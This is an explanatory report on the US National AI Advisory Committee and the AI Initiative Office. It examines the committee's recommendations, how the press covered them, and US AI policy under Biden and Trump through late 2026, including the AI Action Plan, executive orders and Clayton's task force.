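NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) deals with accuracy. The committee issued it in September after an April draft. Developers can test a tool before selling it, but the subcommittee argued in the draft that the tool's real value and risks depend on how it works in practice. It therefore wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, to push federal police agencies to follow a checklist. According to FedScoop, an agency would set out the tool's purpose and limits, assess its likely impact, choose a test method and decide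 what to measure. The committee also wanted agencies to publish the results, and it wanted more money for research with state and local police.

Biometric Update, a trade site, wrongly said in its headline on the approval that federal law enforcement "must now" conduct such tests. The document was advice to the White House and imposed no such duty, as the article made clear further down. FedScoop's coverage was better because it interviewed members for all three stories and did not present the proposals as requirements. Comparable Nextgov/FCW stories on the subcommittee are hard to find, but search engines may not have kept them, so this doesn't show that Nextgov/FCW ignored the subject.

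### Did the White House take the advice?

In a one-page summary from May 2024, NAIAC took some credit for Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The committee wrote that the order "operationalized" many of its recommendations, and the summary listed eight examples. Four of them can be compared closely with the Year 1 Report, and the claim is better supported for some than for others.

The best case for the committee's influence is the appointment of chief AI officers. The committee had asked for an executive order requiring agencies to designate a senior official for AI, followed by an OMB memo on how to choose and empower that person. Biden's order did introduce chief AI officers, and an OMB memo on agencies' use of AI accompanied it. But Nextgov had noted in April 2023 that the Defense Department and the health department already had such posts. The committee had also relied heavily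 on a December 2022 Stanford study, and Daniel Ho, one of the study's three authors, was a NAIAC member. White House staff could have taken the idea directly from that study.

The OMB memo has a longer history. Parker (2023), by then back in academia, told a Senate committee that a law and an executive order, both from 2020, had already directed OMB to write guidance on AI. The White House announced on May 4, 2023 that a draft was coming, nine days after NAIAC released its draft report and seven weeks before NIST announced delivery of the final version. The delivered report cannot have prompted the announcement, but the committee had spent a year talking to officials, including some in the White House, so each could have influenced the other.

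The White House AI Council resembles the Emerging Technology Council that NAIAC had proposed, but the committee wanted a body for all emerging technologies, perhaps led by the vice president. NAIAC's report cites earlier calls for something similar from a 2021 national commission, a failed Senate amendment and a House bill.

The committee recommended trying NIST's framework in at least three agencies, but claims in its summary that the framework was adopted "across federal agencies". If that is accurate, the administration either went well beyond the committee's advice or was following another plan. Congress had ordered the framework, and NIST published it before the committee issued its first report.

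The National AI Research Resource is the weakest example, because a separate task force had finished designing it in January 2023 and NAIAC recommended carrying out that plan. NAIAC's support may have helped with Congress or the budget, but the project was already under way. The remaining four items, which include recruiting AI talent and working with allies, are so broad that almost any administration could have arrived at them on its own.

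Better evidence would be a draft of the order that changed after April 2023 to match the committee's text, or a statement from an official who helped write the order about where a provision came from. The formal response to Congress required by the Federal Advisory Committee Act could also contain evidence. Without these, the strongest sign would be the adoption of a proposal distinctive to NAIAC. The best candidates are the government-wide chief responsible AI officer and the three-agency trial, but the committee lists neither among its successes.

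## 2025–2026: the transition report and OSTP under President Trump

### One vote or two

In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported that NAIAC had voted on the transition report, a set of recommendations for the new administration. Nextgov/FCW expected the report to be published before the end of the month.

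The story relied on one unnamed "person familiar with the document", who was presumably a member of the committee or someone who worked with it, because they called the document "our first report to the new administration". The source was less specific than Nextgov/FCW about when the report would be published and gave no set date.

Nextgov/FCW did not date the vote either, which is a problem because the committee had already held one. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reported that NAIAC had approved a draft with ten priorities at a virtual public meeting on January 28. It quoted three members by name, including the chair, Miriam Vogel. Nextgov/FCW's list of ten subjects was therefore already public and did not need an anonymous source. The new information was that the committee had "finalized" the report.

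Nextgov/FCW may have reported the January vote several weeks late, or the committee may have voted again on a revised text. The draft offers some support for a revision. In it, NAIAC asked Trump to announce a list of AI priorities at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, which was over by March, so a final version would have had to change at least that request. Nextgov/FCW also listed "AI standards and governance" where the draft's eighth subject is "AI Governance", but that could easily be a paraphrase. This evidence doesn't establish that the committee voted twice or that it ever published a final text. Minutes of a February or March meeting would show whether there was a second vote, and NIST's archive of committee reports is the obvious place to look for a final text.

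Nextgov/FCW also wrote incorrectly that Trump had signed the Act in his first term. He vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto. FedScoop made the same mistake, and both may have taken it from the committee's draft, which dates Trump's signature to December 20, 2019, the day he signed the previous year's defense bill. The same sentence of the draft cites the correct law, Public Law 116-283, which did not exist in 2019. Nextgov had reported the veto accurately in January 2021.

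### Ten headings and what was under them

Nextgov/FCW listed the subjects without the recommendations. The draft's summary had at least one proposal for each:

| Subject in Nextgov/FCW's list | Main proposals in the January draft |
|---|---|
| AI in the workforce | A summit of federal, state and local governments; a joint agency strategy for workers whom AI displaces |
| AI awareness and literacy | A national campaign with free learning materials |
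| AI in education | A version of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for schools; "Education Hackathons" |
| AI in science | A review of research funding across agencies, with one body to set priorities |
| AI in health | A subcommittee on the use of health records; a revived task force on health technology |
| AI in government | Full staffing for the Initiative Office; shared testing of AI models for agencies |
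| AI for small business, entrepreneurs and nonprofits | A task force under the Small Business Administration |
| AI standards and governance | Public guidelines on model security; more money for NIST and its AI Safety Institute; international alignment |
| AI for the American people | The Paris announcement; a public call for comment run by OSTP |
| AI in law enforcement | A White House task force on AI threats to people's digital safety |

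The last heading is the most misleading on its own. The proposal in the summary is about protecting people from criminals and others who use AI against them, and it does not cover facial recognition, field tests or the AI use case inventories. From the heading, a reader of Nextgov/FCW would reasonably expect recommendations about how the police use AI, which the Law Enforcement Subcommittee had spent 2024 studying.

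The members plainly wrote for a Republican White House. They opened with competitiveness, proposed a "GI Bill" for AI skills (after the law that paid for veterans' education) and cited Trump's executive orders from 2019 and 2020 throughout the footnotes. But much of the substance came from the Biden years. They wanted agencies to keep building on OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and they supported the AI Safety Institute.

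The committee also repeated its 2023 request that the Initiative Office be fully staffed and have a director. The director would report to a US chief technology officer, and the committee cited Michael Kratsios's appointment to that post in Trump's first term as the example to follow. It was still making this request nearly two and a half years after Lynne Parker left, which suggests that the office had never recovered from her departure.

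FedScoop reported several of these proposals, including the ones on the Initiative Office and the AI Safety Institute. It also reported that links on the committee's NIST page, including the one to members' biographies, now led to the general White House website. Nextgov/FCW focused on the administration's pro-industry attitude, quoted Vice President JD Vance on "unleashing" American AI, and concluded that Trump's response remained to be seen.

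### What became of NAIAC and the Initiative Office

NAIAC still formally existed in July 2026, when NIST last updated the committee's page. NIST was accepting nominations for the committee and its Law Enforcement Subcommittee. The description of members' work, revised for the new administration, said NIST might ask them for recommendations on subjects in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. This is reasonable evidence that the government had not abolished the committee, but the page's meeting schedule was empty, so there is little evidence there that the committee was active.

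The first members joined in April 2022, usually for three years, so most terms would have expired in April 2025, within weeks of Nextgov/FCW's story, unless the commerce secretary renewed them. Charters under the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally last two years, so the September 2024 charter needed renewal by about September 2026. The government's public database of advisory committees should show whether Commerce renewed the charter, who the members are and when they last met. The lack of upcoming meetings in July 2026 does not establish that none were held after January 2025.

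The administration cut many science advisory committees in this period. Those cuts are weak evidence about what happened to NAIAC, because only Congress can abolish it, although an administration can leave such a committee without members or meetings.

GAO's 2025 survey, current as of July that year, included both bodies. It described the Initiative Office as having a director and staff on loan from other agencies, but named no director. GAO worked largely from laws, executive orders, charters and websites, so its entries show what each body was supposed to do, not whether anyone was doing it.

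GAO noted in a footnote to the survey that, according to OSTP, another body in the rules, the National Council for the American Worker, no longer existed. The entries for NAIAC and the Initiative Office have no such note. OSTP had a chance to report that they were defunct and apparently did not, which is weak evidence that both survived at least formally. It remains unclear whether the Initiative Office had a director after January 2025.

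GAO also listed another panel of outside experts that could compete for NAIAC's role, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025. The president's science and technology assistant and his special advisor for AI and crypto co-chair the council, so it has much more direct access to the president than NAIAC, whose reports go through the Commerce Department.

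### Kratsios and the AI Action Plan

Kratsios, whom Nextgov had quoted at the Initiative Office's launch in 2021, returned to the White House as director of OSTP. The Senate confirmed him on March 25, 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). He is also assistant to the president for science and technology, a post that needs no Senate vote. *Senate Hearing 119-284* lists him under both titles. Trump's orders on AI often assign work to the assistant, and reporters tend to describe it as work for OSTP. In practice the same person is in charge, but Congress created OSTP, while the assistant belongs to the president's personal staff.

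Trump's order of January 23, 2025, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, assigned the AI Action Plan to the science and technology assistant, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser, not to the Initiative Office. It gave them 180 days to write the plan.

The administration released the plan in July 2025, with more than 90 policy actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, CIO Dive reported. David Sacks, then the White House "AI and crypto czar", presented it on a press call as part of a race with other countries. OSTP's director was one of several authors.

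Before writing the plan, the White House asked for public comments and received more than 10,000. This resembles NAIAC's proposal that OSTP ask Americans about their priorities and then publish a national strategy. But Trump ordered the plan five days before the committee voted on its draft, so the vote cannot explain his decision. NAIAC's members might have influenced the consultation informally, since Vogel told the January meeting that many of the new staff had worked with the committee from its beginning.

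Parker, the Initiative Office's founding director, was one such person. She returned to OSTP in January 2025 and has since left again. Her return did not necessarily mean that the office had a director again.

On January 14, 2026, Kratsios testified about the plan to the House Science Committee. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, he told members that the White House was coordinating the work across the government, and he summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing "energy dominance" and exporting American technology. NAIAC's draft also addressed competitiveness, but it gave far more attention to schools, displaced workers and public understanding of AI.

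The hearing also concerned reauthorizing the Act. The Initiative runs until 2031, but Congress had authorized specific sums for its research programs only through fiscal 2025. A new law could renew those authorizations and also change or abolish the Initiative Office and NAIAC, so reauthorization matters more to these two bodies than anything in the Action Plan.

Two months later, the administration sent Congress its own policy framework, which included requests for protections for children and attention to how data centers affect nearby communities. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called a costly mixture of state AI laws.

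### The June 2026 order

Before Trump signed his next major order, Nextgov/FCW reported in May 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, would help oversee advanced AI. It also saw an outline of the order, which asked companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before their public release.

Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. Defense One (2026) reported that the final order encouraged companies to give 30 days' access and barred agencies from requiring licenses or advance approval. The White House had dropped an earlier version two weeks before, after companies complained of overregulation. Because Nextgov/FCW had the outline, readers of Defense One, its sister title, could see how much the requirement had shrunk, which they could not have learned from the final order alone.

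OSTP had a limited role in the executive order. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) listed it with NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others that had 60 days to set up a classified process for evaluating models. The NSA would then consult them and decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models", the advanced models to which the order's voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the 60-day deadline as August 1 and includes Kratsios, as assistant to the president, among the officials who had to write the framework.

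Other officials had more prominent jobs. The Treasury Department would lead a new clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had a role in designating the covered models, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS questioned whether Treasury should lead the clearinghouse when most of the government's cyber expertise was elsewhere.

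In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, published by Defense One in August, Tucker (2026) reported that many details of the new process were confidential. Reporters covering it depend much more on leaks than those who followed NAIAC's public work on AI safety in 2024. An outline obtained in May may be the only evidence of an option that officials had rejected by June.

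### The "super intelligence" order and the accord

On September 29, 2026, Nextgov/FCW covered two announcements in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The story's summary emphasized Vance's remarks in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The order and the accord are separate documents, though the headline makes them easy to confuse. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) that Trump had signed the order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, explained that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the government now uses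 the term for the whole field. An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, so the Initiative Office and NAIAC keep their legal names. A search for later government documents about them may need both terms.

In the accord, six AI companies agreed to safety measures on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were complying.

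### Clayton's task force

Trump next chose an "AI czar" from outside OSTP. On October 5, Nextgov/FCW's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Government Executive also carried the story. The Wall Street Journal had published the 120-day figure two days earlier, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The Journal also reported that the group would determine what the federal government was responsible for.

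Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group, which Trump named the "Super Intelligence Force", had formally adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

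Trump wrote that the force would coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). This work overlaps heavily with the Initiative Office's contact and outreach duties under the Act. The president can ask another official to do similar work without changing the Act, but a company or civil rights group looking for the government's main contact on AI in October 2026 would have gone to Clayton.

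### What OSTP kept

OSTP lost the most visible coordinating job but gained influence over how AI models are tested. The AI Safety Institute, which NAIAC had wanted to strengthen, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still part of the Commerce Department. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios at OSTP and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who heads a separate White House office.

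Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, according to an unnamed Commerce official cited by The Information. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce. Reuters had not independently confirmed the plan when it published the story.

The Associated Press partly supported this account on November 8 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to "an office of the White House". An informal reporting line is a smaller change than the move of three people to the White House that The Information described. The names of Kratsios and Cairncross also come from The Information, so the claim that CAISI staff answer to OSTP is plausible but depends on anonymous sources at one outlet.

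If it is right, OSTP has taken on work that the Act never gave it. OSTP normally advises and coordinates, while CAISI examines particular companies' models. Critics told the AP that political pressure could lead the center to soften or withhold its findings. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It stopped before the reported move in October, but not necessarily before Kratsios and Cairncross became involved in the spring.

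OSTP also continued its work on AI for science. Its 2026 announcements on the White House website include science medals, a meeting of G20 ministers, and more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a national program to use AI in research.

The White House told the AP that Trump had asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. Kratsios co-chairs the council as the president's science and technology assistant, which gives him another way to take part in the debate over AI's dangers. NAIAC's mandate would also have allowed it to write such a report. Clayton's separate report is due around the beginning of February 2027.
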